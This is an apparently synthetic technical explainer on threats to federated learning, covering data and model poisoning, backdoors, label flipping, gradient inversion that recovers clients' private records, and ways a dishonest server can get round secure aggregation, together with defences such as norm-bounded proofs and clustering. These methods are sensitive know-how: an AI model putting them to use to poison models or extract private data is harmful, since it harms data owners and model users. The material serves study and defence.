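# Security threat models in federated learning: data poisoning, model poisoning and the communication layer

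## How federated learning works and where an attacker can stand

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the copy. The server averages the changes from many clients, applies the average to the shared model and sends the clients the new version for another round. The method dates from around 2016, and Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, was one of the earliest products to use it.

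Gboard suggests the next word as a person types. Its model needs a great deal of real typing to learn which words tend to follow which, and a keyboard has access to much of what a person types into a phone, including messages, searches and notes. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), a Google paper on the keyboard's search suggestions, put the number of installs at over a billion that year. A company that gathered all that text in one place would hold an enormous archive of private writing. With federated learning, the text stays on the phone, and the phone sends out a long list of small numerical adjustments to the model. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, call the principle data minimisation, which means collecting only what a given computation needs, combining it as early as possible and discarding it as soon as possible. The adjustments can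 still leak information about the text. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, recovered typed words from the adjustments to Gboard's next-word model. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' adjustments.

Federated learning worked well enough to be used in a product. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes a model that predicts the next word and has about 1.4 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Phones belonging to 1.5 million people trained it on 600 million sentences, in 3,000 rounds over five days. Its first suggestion was correct 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.0 percent for an older model based on counts of word sequences.

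The server cannot check the training data because it has no access to them. It builds the model from updates sent by machines outside its control, over networks that its operator usually does not own.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, set it out as follows. There are n clients, and client i holds a dataset Dᵢ. At the start of round t the server has the global model from the round before, fₜ₋₁. It picks m of the n clients at random and sends them that model. Each of the m clients trains the model on its own dataset for a fixed number of passes, then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with. The difference is its update, Uᵢ. The clients send their updates back, and the server computes

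fₜ = fₜ₋₁ + η · (1/m) · (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₘ)

where η (eta) is a step size that the server's operator sets. With η = 1 the global model moves by the full average of the updates, and with η = 0.5 it moves half as far.

Suppose the model is a single number, the score for suggesting "morning" after "good", and its current value is 2.0. The server sends this value to clients A, B and C. A's owner writes "good morning" every day, so training on A's phone raises the score to 2.6. B's owner prefers "good evening", so training there lowers it to 1.7. Training on C raises it to 2.3. The three updates are +0.6, −0.3 and +0.3. Their average is 0.2, so with η = 1 the new global score is 2.2. In a real model, the server does the same arithmetic for every parameter, so an update to the next-word model above is a list of 1.4 million numbers.

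The formula doesn't limit the size of an update. Each of the m updates has the same weight, 1/m, whether it moves the score by 0.3 or by 300. The server also averages only the updates it receives, and some phones drop out because they lose their connection or their owners pick them up. Bonawitz and colleagues found that between 6 and 10 percent of the selected phones dropped out of an average round in Google's system, so the server typically invited 130 percent of the number it needed and ignored any that reported late. If too few phones reported in time, the server abandoned the round and kept the old model.

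### Who takes part, and what they hold

Random selection is less even in practice than the formula suggests. A phone in Google's system is available only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, and the server samples from the phones available at the time. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese language model that Google trained for 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each of 3,000 rounds. Some 35.5 million devices were available at some point, and 8.5 million of them contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so each contributing device took part a little more than twice on average. Devices that were available often, or when few others were, had better odds. An attacker with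 a single phone would get very few chances to influence such a model, though one who kept many phones plugged in around the clock would do better than the average owner.

The clients' data also differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each example is drawn independently from the same source. Data on phones are non-IID, since one owner writes in Welsh, another types mostly football scores, and a third hardly types. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) sort the differences into labels (which answers occur in a client's data), features (what the inputs look like) and quantity, and argue that these differences make poisoning easier and defences weaker. Honest updates from very different clients already point in different directions, so a server that rejects unusual updates will reject those from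 honest clients with uncommon data as well as those from attackers.

Non-IID data also make the model depend on a few clients for some of what it learns. Suppose 5 of 100 clients write in Welsh and the server picks 10 clients at random each round. The chance that a round includes none of the five is about 58 percent, and the model learns about Welsh from its clients only in the rounds that include at least one of them. Welsh text would be an example of a target population, a class or group of inputs on which an attacker might want the model to fail.

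A cross-device system has a very large number of clients, such as phones, each of which takes part rarely. A cross-silo system joins a small number of organisations, which all take part in every round and usually have more capable computers than phones. Hospitals have trained models on medical records this way, and banks have trained fraud detectors. If five hospitals train together, an attacker who controls one supplies a fifth of the average in every round, but the other four know who their partners are and can question them. A cross-device system is open to anybody with a phone, and Severi and colleagues assume that an attacker can join one as an ordinary client.

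### The path of an update

On an Android phone, each app keeps the training examples for its updates in a small store, such as a database of past suggestions and whether the owner accepted them. The phone's owner, malware or anyone else who can write to that store can add false examples, which is data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The attacker need not break into anything. Bonawitz and colleagues, for example, mention content farms that steer a model with uncompromised phones, and say that they do not address the problem.

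Then the phone trains. An attacker who controls the training program can change the learning rate, the number of passes or the quantity that training tries to minimise. The attacker can also skip training and send any numbers. Both are model poisoning. NIST defines the term broadly, as any attack in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters, and includes malicious code from a supplier. In federated learning it means crafting or changing the update before the server receives it. This gives the attacker more freedom than data poisoning, which can yield only the updates that the genuine training program can produce from some set of examples. If client C in the worked round reported +6.0 instead of +0.3, the average would be 2.1 and the new score 4.1, far above the score that any of the three phones had reached.

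Google's main defense against this was attestation, a check that the device and the app are genuine. Each request to the server includes a token that a separate service verifies, chiefly to keep out botnets. Bonawitz and colleagues say this gives "some protection" against compromised devices, but it does not stop a genuine phone from training on false sentences.

The update now leaves the device, usually by radio. The first stretch, from the phone to a Wi-Fi router or a mobile mast, is the access network, and an attacker close enough can jam it. Because jammers have limited range, disrupting clients scattered over a country would require a great many of them. Beyond the access network, the update crosses the internet, either over a direct connection or through a chain of relays, and a single compromised router may sit on the route of many clients. An attacker can also divert traffic towards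 a location that suits them by corrupting the routing information that networks exchange.

Gboard's updates travel over encrypted connections, which hide their contents and expose tampering. An eavesdropper can still see which phone is exchanging data with the server and when, and encryption can't stop a router from dropping packets. If A's update is lost in the worked round, the server averages −0.3 and +0.3, gets zero, and leaves the score at 2.0, even though A, B and C were all honest and the server followed the formula. One missing update is unlikely to raise suspicion, because some phones drop out of nearly every large round anyway.

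The server receives every update, which makes it the most powerful position for an attacker. A dishonest operator, or an intruder with the same access, could choose which clients take part, read individual updates unless secure aggregation hides them, and change the average or the finished model directly. Google's precautions were largely organisational: access lists, code review, and a rule that more than one person must approve sensitive operations. Its servers also combined updates in memory and kept no log of individual ones.

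Finally, the server sends the new global model to the clients, including any attacker who is also a client. Severi and colleagues therefore assume that their attacker has the global model from every round. This assumption is reasonable, but it gives the attacker a large advantage, because an attacker with two successive versions can test both on the target population and see whether the round in between made the model better or worse on that population.

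Gboard no longer works quite like this. In the system that Daly and colleagues now run, a phone encrypts its training data and uploads them once. Programs inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a server's hardware that the operator cannot look into, then do all the training. Before uploading, the phone can check which programs will be able to decrypt its data. Two years earlier, Google's *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a definition of federated learning that allows this design, because it is based on clients' control over their data and drops the older condition that raw data never leave the device. The change removes only one place for an attacker to stand. The phone no longer sends an update that could be forged, but it can still upload false sentences, and a router can still block the upload. The rest of the literature and most systems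 outside Google still use the older arrangement.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and position

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and where in the system the attacker sits. A claim that a defence works means little without one, because a defence that stops a careless attacker on one phone may fail against a patient engineer at a network operator.

An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy on all inputs. NIST classifies this as an availability attack because a model that is wrong about everything is as useless as one that is switched off. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on chosen inputs or one chosen class, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. In NIST's example, the feature is a small square of white pixels, and the model gives any picture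 containing the square the label the attacker wants.

Untargeted attacks are the easiest to notice because they lower overall accuracy. A targeted attack may barely lower it. If the target class makes up 1 percent of the test examples, a model that misclassifies all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. A backdoor can leave accuracy on an ordinary test set unchanged, because no picture in it contains the white square.

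NIST places attackers on a scale according to how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the finished model. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and a malicious client is normally one of them because it has the global model but not the other clients' data. The scale poorly describes attackers on the network, whose capabilities depend on whether the traffic is encrypted and how many of the clients' connections they can watch. Such an attacker may know a lot about the network but little about machine learning.

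The attacker's position has received the least attention of the four. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes participants, the server and outsiders, and lists intercepting communication among the things an outsider can do. But its classification assigns both targeted and untargeted attacks to participants alone, and its table has no column for outsiders.

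NIST's account of attacker capabilities has a similar gap. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model might have: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data, control of source code, the ability to query the model, and limited or unlimited control over labels. Someone who drops honest updates on their way to the server needs none of these. The report leaves attacks on the platforms beneath AI systems to older cybersecurity taxonomies, probably deliberately, since Alina Oprea co-wrote both the report and the 2022 paper on network-level adversaries. But a conventional security taxonomy would record a few blocked connections as a small denial of service, and it has no category for the effect on the model, such as no longer learning Welsh.

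## Why the server is kept from seeing single updates

A client computes its update from private data, and anyone who reads the update can learn a lot about that data. This is plainest in language models, which have a table with a row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Within that table, a training step on a sentence changes only the rows for the words in the sentence. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) point out in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that an update therefore reveals which words a client trained on, though not their order. Extracting other kinds of data takes more arithmetic, but in the simplest model a single division is enough.

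### Recovering one record by division

The gradient of a parameter is the rate at which the model's error changes as that parameter changes. A training step moves each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient. After one step, a client's update is its list of gradients multiplied by a constant, the negative of the learning rate.

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a number called the bias. With inputs x, weights w and bias b, one output of the layer is y = w·x + b. Let L be the model's error on a single training example. By the chain rule,

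∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) · x

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y

The factor ∂L/∂y appears in both lines, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives exactly x, the client's private input. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) gives this derivation and its one condition, that the bias gradient is not zero.

Suppose a client's only record describes a household with 3 people and 5 rooms, and the model predicts its electricity use. The weights are 0.2 and 0.1 and the bias is 0.4, so the prediction is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5. The correct answer is 1.0. If the loss is half the squared difference, its derivative with respect to the prediction is 0.5, and the gradients are 1.5 and 2.5 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, the client sends the update −0.15, −0.25, −0.05. The server can divide the first two numbers by the third to get 3 and 5, without knowing the correct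 answer or the learning rate.

When a batch contains more than one record, the server gets a weighted average of them, which may not match any single record. For example, if the client also trains on a household with 1 person and 1 room, and the model's prediction for it is too high by the same 0.5, the division gives 2 and 3, the average of the two households.

### Deep networks and larger batches

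Most image networks don't begin with a linear layer of this kind, so Zhu and colleagues recovered the data by repeatedly adjusting a guess. The server has the model and can compute the gradients that any guess would produce. Their attack starts from random noise, computes its gradients, and adjusts the noise to reduce the squared distance between those gradients and the client's. After enough repetitions, the noise turns into the client's picture. On text, the attack started from random words and came close to the original sentences of a conference announcement within 30 iterations.

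The experiments used batches of at most eight images and untrained networks, which the researchers had modified to make the optimisation easier. Still, the obvious defence, adding noise to the gradients, reduced accuracy. Noise of variance 0.001 lowered it from 76.3 to 73.3 percent on a standard image task and did not stop the attack. Noise of variance 0.01 stopped the attack but lowered accuracy to 45.3 percent. Setting more than a fifth of the gradients to zero worked better.

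A year later, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, reconstructed recognisable photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network. They compared only the direction of the gradients, not their size, which shrinks as a model improves. Two photographs of tench came out clearly, but one of a black swan leaked almost nothing. When a client averaged the gradients of 100 images, several were still recoverable. Later attacks also struggled with batches, and Fowl and colleagues cite one that recovered 28 percent of the images in a batch of 48. Researchers have since extended these attacks, known as gradient inversion, to larger batches, to leaks that build up over many rounds, and to text, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

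### A server that alters the model

In all these attacks the server is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the training procedure and only studies what it receives. A malicious server can do more, because it chooses the parameters that clients train.

Fowl and colleagues had the server insert an extra layer whose neurons all measure one property, such as an image's brightness. Each neuron has its own threshold and responds only to images brighter than that. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons cancels the contribution of every image that activated both and leaves only those images whose brightness falls between the two thresholds. If only one image is left, division recovers an exact copy of it. With 156 thresholds, the server recovers, on average, more than half of a batch of 64 images.

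Clients usually agree on the model's design in advance, so an extra layer is easy to notice. Later attacks, such as *ARES* (2026), change only the numbers inside the agreed design. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another such attack, which also lets the attacker know which reconstructions are correct. This certainty matters for tables of numbers because a false household record looks as plausible as a true one, whereas a person can see that a reconstructed photograph has failed.

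Their server gives all 1,000 neurons of the first layer the same weights but different thresholds, which divide the client's records into slices. For each slice, the gradients yield a weighted sum of the records in it. A sum of zero means the slice is empty, and in the next round the server places finer thresholds inside the slices that aren't empty. It also redraws the weights of the last layer each round, which changes the weight of every record in the sums. If a slice holds one record, its sums from two rounds are both multiples of that record and therefore of each other. If it holds the two households above, the server might get (4, 6) in one round, with weights 1 and 1, and (6, 8) in the next, with weights 1 and 3. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the slice must hold more than one record, and the server divides it again.

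On a client with 2,048 records from an income dataset, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and verified them all by round 12. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds even with favourable settings. After 4 rounds it had nearly 1,000 true records mixed with about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

This result needs a client that takes part in about a dozen rounds, uses all its records each time and never checks the model. That describes a hospital better than a phone, which takes part only rarely. A client that does check the model may catch the attack. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) tested four recent attacks by malicious servers and reports that clients can detect them by looking for improbable patterns in the weights and for odd jumps in the error and the gradients.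 A thousand neurons with identical weights would be such a pattern. How often gradient inversion is a realistic danger remains unsettled, as *SPEAR++* (2025) acknowledges, but the safest course is to keep single updates from the server.

### Adding numbers that nobody can read

FedAvg needs only the sum of the updates, so it works unchanged under secure aggregation. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol designed for phones.

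For example, three clients, A, B and C, might have updates 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a random number, or mask, that the server does not know: 10 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. In each pair, the client earlier in the alphabet adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10, +3 | 17 |
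| B | 7 | −10, +6 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −3, −6 | −8 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds 17, 3 and −8 and gets 12, the true sum, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, and the masks are uniformly random over the whole range, so each message on its own looks like random noise.

A real update has millions of entries, and each entry needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging such long lists, each pair of phones agrees on one short secret, and both phones use the same formula to expand it into a full list of masks. Phones usually can't contact each other directly, so the server passes on their public keys, which let each pair derive a secret that the server can't derive. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that 1,024 clients with about a million entries each would send 1.73 times as much data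 as they would without protection.

Now suppose that C loses its connection after the clients have agreed on the masks. The server has 17 + 3 = 20, but A's and B's updates sum to 11. The other 9 is the sum of the masks 3 and 6, which C should have cancelled. The protocol handles this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into n pieces so that any t of them can rebuild it and fewer than t reveal nothing. Before sending anything else, C splits the key behind its masks among the clients. With t = 2, A and B send their pieces to the server, which rebuilds the key, computes these masks, and subtracts them from 20 to get 11.

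But C might only have been slow. If its −8 arrived after the server had rebuilt the key, the server could add back 9 and read C's update, 1. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and splits the secret behind that mask too. If C's second mask is 20, its late message is 12, and removing the pairwise masks gives 21, which still hides the update. The other clients hand over pieces of the first secret if a client dropped out, or pieces of the second if it stayed, and honest clients never hand over both for the same client. A dishonest server could tell some clients that C had left and others that it had stayed, so the stricter version of the protocol requires the clients to sign a common list of those that stayed.

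If fewer than t clients remain at any stage, the protocol stops and the server gets no sum. A high t makes this more likely, but a low t makes collusion easier, since t dishonest clients could pool their pieces and unmask another client's update for the server.

### Getting round the protocol

The stricter version also needs a trusted register of clients' identities, because without one the server could invent clients. If B and C existed only on the server's machines, the server would know their updates and could subtract 7 and 1 from 12 to obtain A's. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, argues that a server that can't be trusted with data can't be relied on not to invent clients, and that it might bribe or impersonate whoever keeps the register. Gilbert proposes that clients add noise to their updates in proportion to the number of participants, so that much of the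 noise averages out in the sum.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack that gets around the protocol without using false clients or breaking the cryptography. The server sends A the genuine model and sends B and C altered versions whose parameters make training produce an update of zero, whatever the data. The masks cancel as usual, and the sum is 4 + 0 + 0, which is A's update. The attack works with any number of clients, because all but one contribute zero. It requires the server to send different models to different clients in the same round, so clients could expose it by comparing the models they received.

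### What a hidden update can carry

Secure aggregation also protects a dishonest client. If C sends 100 instead of 1, the server sees a sum of 111 and cannot tell which client caused it. If C sends 3, the sum is 14 and nothing looks wrong. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that attackers can submit any parameters when the protocol encrypts each client's contribution. One large enough update can replace the whole model.

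The usual defence is robust aggregation, a rule for combining updates that limits the effect of extreme or malicious ones, such as taking the median. The median of 4, 7 and 100 is 7, so C gains little by sending 100. But the server needs the separate numbers to find a median, and it has only their sum. General cryptographic methods could compute a median on hidden updates, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, consider the resources they need prohibitive at this scale.

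RoFL, their own system, enforces a simpler rule. The server sets a limit on the size, or norm, of an update, and honest clients shrink any update that exceeds it, a step called norm clipping. Each client then seals every entry of its update in a cryptographic commitment, which hides the number and prevents the client from changing it later. The server can still add the sealed numbers together. Each client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sealed update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. With a limit of 10, A, B and C can prove that their updates of 4, 7 and 1 are small enough. A client that has sealed 100 can't produce a valid proof, so the server can identify and reject it.

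For an update of 8,192 entries, a client needed 5.5 seconds to produce the proof on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors, and the server needed 0.57 seconds to check it. The message was about 1.6 megabytes, versus 33 kilobytes for the numbers alone at four bytes each. The time to produce a proof rises in proportion to the number of entries, so a full proof for Google's early next-word model, with its 1.4 million parameters, would take about 16 minutes on the same machine and longer on a phone. Lycklama and colleagues therefore let the server check a random sample of entries, which it picks only after the client has committed to all of them. If 1 percent of the entries break the limit, a sample of 500 misses them all less than 1 percent of the time. Sampling works for a limit on each entry but not for a limit on the update's overall length, because a single huge unchecked entry could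 make the sum of squares wrap around to a small number.

A limit on update size can't detect a small update that teaches the model something false. In the experiments, the limit stopped a lone client from planting a backdoor for common inputs in one round. It was much less effective against attacks on rare inputs, such as making the model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, because few honest clients have examples that would correct the error.

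Aggregating updates in groups gives the server a little more to inspect. Suppose twelve clients form four groups, and secure aggregation reveals the sums 12, 10, 14 and 111. The server can discard the last group without reading any single update, but it also loses the work of that group's honest members. Smaller groups reduce this loss but make individual updates less private. In a group of two, either client can subtract its own update from the sum to find the other's.

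Two servers can split the work instead. In a scheme called LSFL, each client adds random noise to its update for one server and subtracts the same noise for the other. Client A might turn 4 into 13 and −5, and client B might turn 7 into 9 and 5. Neither server can learn an update from its own number, and the noise cancels when they combine their totals. To find bad updates, the second server halves each number it holds, subtracts the overall average, and sends the results to the first server. In *DSFL*, Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) show that this step lets a single dishonest client undo the protection. If the average is 4, the first server receives −6.5 for A and −1.5 for B. Once A reveals its −5 to the first server, that server can work out the average, then B's other number, 5, and then B's update, (9 + 5) / 2 = 7.

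DSFL keeps the two servers and adds groups, along with a score that falls when a client's contributions deviate too far. Herath and colleagues report an overhead of 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes per round, and good accuracy with up to 30 percent of clients malicious. That is far less overhead than RoFL's proofs add, but both servers must still follow the protocol. Lycklama and colleagues rejected designs with several servers because it is hard in practice to find operators whom everyone trusts not to collude.

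### What Google's systems do

Google has used secure aggregation in production, but the basic protocol did not suit its model for next-word prediction in Gboard. *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (2024), by Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues, several of them at Google, explains why. Google's systems also aim for differential privacy, which means adding enough noise that nobody can tell from the model whether any one person took part. If the noise in each round is independent, every phone can add a small share of it before masking its update, and secure aggregation still works. Noise that is correlated across rounds gives a more accurate model for the same privacy, but somebody has to keep track of it while phones come and go. Google chose correlated noise for the Gboard model and relied on a trusted server to add it. The paper proposes a protocol that would remove the need to trust the server, but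 its security is guaranteed only if clients follow the protocol, so the guarantee does not cover clients that poison the model.

By 2026 Google had a different approach, the secure enclaves that Daly and colleagues describe. A program inside an enclave could examine or limit each phone's contribution without showing it to anyone, which would ease the conflict between privacy and inspection for users who trust the hardware. The program would still have no sure way to distinguish false sentences from real ones.

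## Label flipping: poisoning the training data

The easiest way to make false training data is to put wrong labels on real examples. In a label-flipping attack, a malicious client relabels all its examples of one class (the source class) as another (the target class). For example, it might label all its dog pictures "cat" without changing the pictures themselves. The client then runs the genuine training program and sends the resulting update. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) studied the attack in detail in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, and papers from 2026 still use their version as a baseline.

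The attacker must control the data on some clients, which they can do by adding their own devices, compromising other people's or bribing the owners. They don't need to know the model's design, the loss function or what data other clients hold. Attestation would not catch them because they don't change the training software.

Label flipping can also be untargeted. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, lists random flips and inverse flips. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, an inverse flip changes class 2 to class 7, class 3 to class 6, and so on.

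### What one wrong label does

Logistic regression, a very simple classifier, shows why a flipped label matters. It multiplies a list of inputs x by weights w and turns the result into a probability p. Let the label y be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. With the usual loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), the gradient for the weights is

∂L/∂w = (p − y) · x

Suppose the model assigns a probability of p = 0.9 that a picture of a dog shows a dog. With the correct label, the gradient is (0.9 − 1)x = −0.1x. With the flipped label, it is (0.9 − 0)x = +0.9x. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so with a learning rate of 1 an honest client's update is +0.1x and a malicious client's is −0.9x. The flip reverses the update. It also makes the update nine times as large, because the model was already nearly right and the true label produces only a small correction.

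Averaging the clients' updates weakens the attack. If 50 clients hold this picture and one of them flips its label, the average update is (49 × 0.1x − 0.9x) / 50 = 0.08x, compared with 0.1x without the attack, so p still rises. With ten clients, the nine honest updates and the malicious one cancel exactly. With five, the average is −0.1x, so p falls until it reaches 0.8, where the four honest updates of 0.2x each cancel the malicious update of −0.8x. In general, if a fraction q of the copies carry the wrong label, p settles at 1 − q, so the model still classifies the picture as a dog until the attacker has flipped more than half of the copies.

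Real training is more complicated, since pictures differ and clients take many steps before they report. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a few malicious clients should do little harm and honest clients should repair damage quickly, because their updates are largest when the model is most wrong. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites work that found flipped labels largely ineffective in federated learning because honest updates dilute the malicious ones.

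### Fifty clients, ten classes

Tolpegin and colleagues used two standard image collections with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). They divided the training pictures evenly and at random among 50 clients, so the data were IID, and trained for 200 rounds with five clients in each. A CIFAR-10 client held 1,000 pictures, about 100 per class, so a malicious client changed only about 100 labels.

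Recall on the source class is the share of its test pictures that the model labels correctly. The table gives the loss of recall in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for different shares of malicious clients. The second column counts the test pictures from the source class that a model trained without an attack already mistook for the target class.

| Flip | Mistakes without attack | 2% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
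|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 1.4 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | −1.0 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

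A single malicious client, 2 percent of the total, had almost no effect. With five, the source class lost between 2 and 16 points. The attack often did the most damage to airplanes and birds, even though the model confused that pair least beforehand, so an attacker would have trouble predicting which flip works best.

With 40 percent of clients malicious, the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 percent, because dogs make up a tenth of the test pictures and a model that labels more pictures "cat" also misses fewer real cats. The other classes barely changed. With 10 percent of clients malicious, recall over the eight classes outside the flipped pair changed by at most 0.34 points combined.

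### Early and late poisoning

The timing of the attack mattered more than its length. When malicious clients took part only before round 75, recall dropped and then recovered soon after they left. The final models were about as good as unpoisoned ones, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level.

When the attack began at round 75, recall varied with the number of malicious clients in each round. Three or four more than in the previous round could lower it by 40 to 60 percentage points, and a similar decrease could restore it just as fast. The final model's recall therefore depended heavily on which clients took part in the last round. The model recognised 57.5 percent of dogs if that round included at least one malicious client and 73.1 percent if it included none. For coats, the figures were 51.5 and 89.6 percent.

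An attacker can improve the odds that malicious devices are selected for a training round by keeping them plugged in and online when honest ones are not. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving malicious devices a 60 to 90 percent chance of filling each place in a round. Recall could then fall by more than 20 points if at least 10 percent of all devices were malicious. Below that share, extra availability made little difference because there were too few malicious devices to fill the places.

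These swings are largely due to the small rounds, in which each client contributes a fifth of the average. In a round of 6,500 phones, like those of Google's Japanese language model, one phone more or less would barely change the average. The results also suggest an easy precaution. If the server has test data for the class under attack, it can test the models from several late rounds and keep a good one.

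### How much of the class the attacker holds

When data are non-IID, the share of malicious clients can be a poor guide to the threat they pose. In *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), ten clients trained a model to recognise simple sketches, and malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. The clients held very different numbers of circles.

| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Circles classified as donuts |
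|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% |

Five malicious clients did no damage, but three who held most of the circles did some, and it was still growing when training stopped after 50 rounds. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that averaging roughly fits the model to everyone's pooled data, which pushes it towards labelling circles "donut" only when most of the circles carry that label. The logistic example has the same threshold.

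The CIFAR-10 model failed well before that point, with 40 percent of the dog labels flipped. The different set-ups probably explain this. In the sketch experiment, all ten clients took part in every round and trained only the last layer of a model that already worked. Tolpegin and colleagues had clients train every layer and drew only five for each round, so when 40 percent of clients were malicious, they formed a majority in about three rounds in ten.

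The best target for an attacker is a class that few clients have examples of. If only five of 100 clients write in Welsh, and those five write about the same amount, an attacker who controls three of them controls most of the Welsh training data.

### Looking for clusters among the updates

Tolpegin and colleagues propose a defence that uses only a small part of each update. The last layer of a classifier has one output per class, each with its own weights. To check for an attack on the "dog" class, the server collects the changes to the "dog" output's weights from every update over many rounds. It rescales them and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Keeping two directions allows each update to be plotted as a point in two dimensions. If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it repeats the procedure for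 each one.

The gradient formula explains why this can work. For the "dog" output, each example contributes p − 1 if its label is "dog" and p otherwise, where p is the probability the model gives to "dog". An honest client with 100 dogs therefore has 100 examples that raise the output. A client that has relabelled all its dogs has none, and its dog pictures push the output down strongly because p is high for them. In the experiments, where 2 to 20 percent of clients were malicious, the malicious clients' updates formed a visibly separate cluster. The server could then ignore those clients and let the honest ones repair the model.

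The procedure ends with a plot, so someone still has to decide which cluster is malicious. It also requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. These tests used only IID data. With non-IID data, an honest client may have no pictures of dogs, and it then also sends an update in which every example lowers the "dog" output. When honest clients differ this much, their points spread out, and the malicious ones can be hard to distinguish from them.

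*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) gives an example from mobile base stations. Three poisoned models stood out on a PCA plot when all stations had the same traffic and the same number and distribution of users. When these varied between stations, the unpoisoned models spread out, and the poisoned ones were hard to identify by eye.

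Choosing more carefully what to compare helps somewhat. In *FL-Defender* (2022), PCA separated good updates from bad ones more clearly when it used only the last layer, because the other layers add differences unrelated to the attack. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) has a separate rule for extremely non-IID data. The server finds the two outputs with the largest gradients in each client's update, which are probably the source and target classes of the attack, and compares clients that have the same two.

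A server with some clean data can also use FLTrust. The server trains on its own examples, weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches the server's own update, and scales all updates to the same length. With 1,000 clean sketches, this reduced the success rate of the three-client attack on circles from 12.6 to 0.8 percent, even though the clients' data were non-IID. It did not help when every client was malicious.

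### Generated poison

A client that has no pictures of dogs has no dog labels to flip, but newer attacks can generate the missing examples. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes clients that generate pictures of digits missing from their own data and give them wrong labels. They use a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes pictures to match a given label and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

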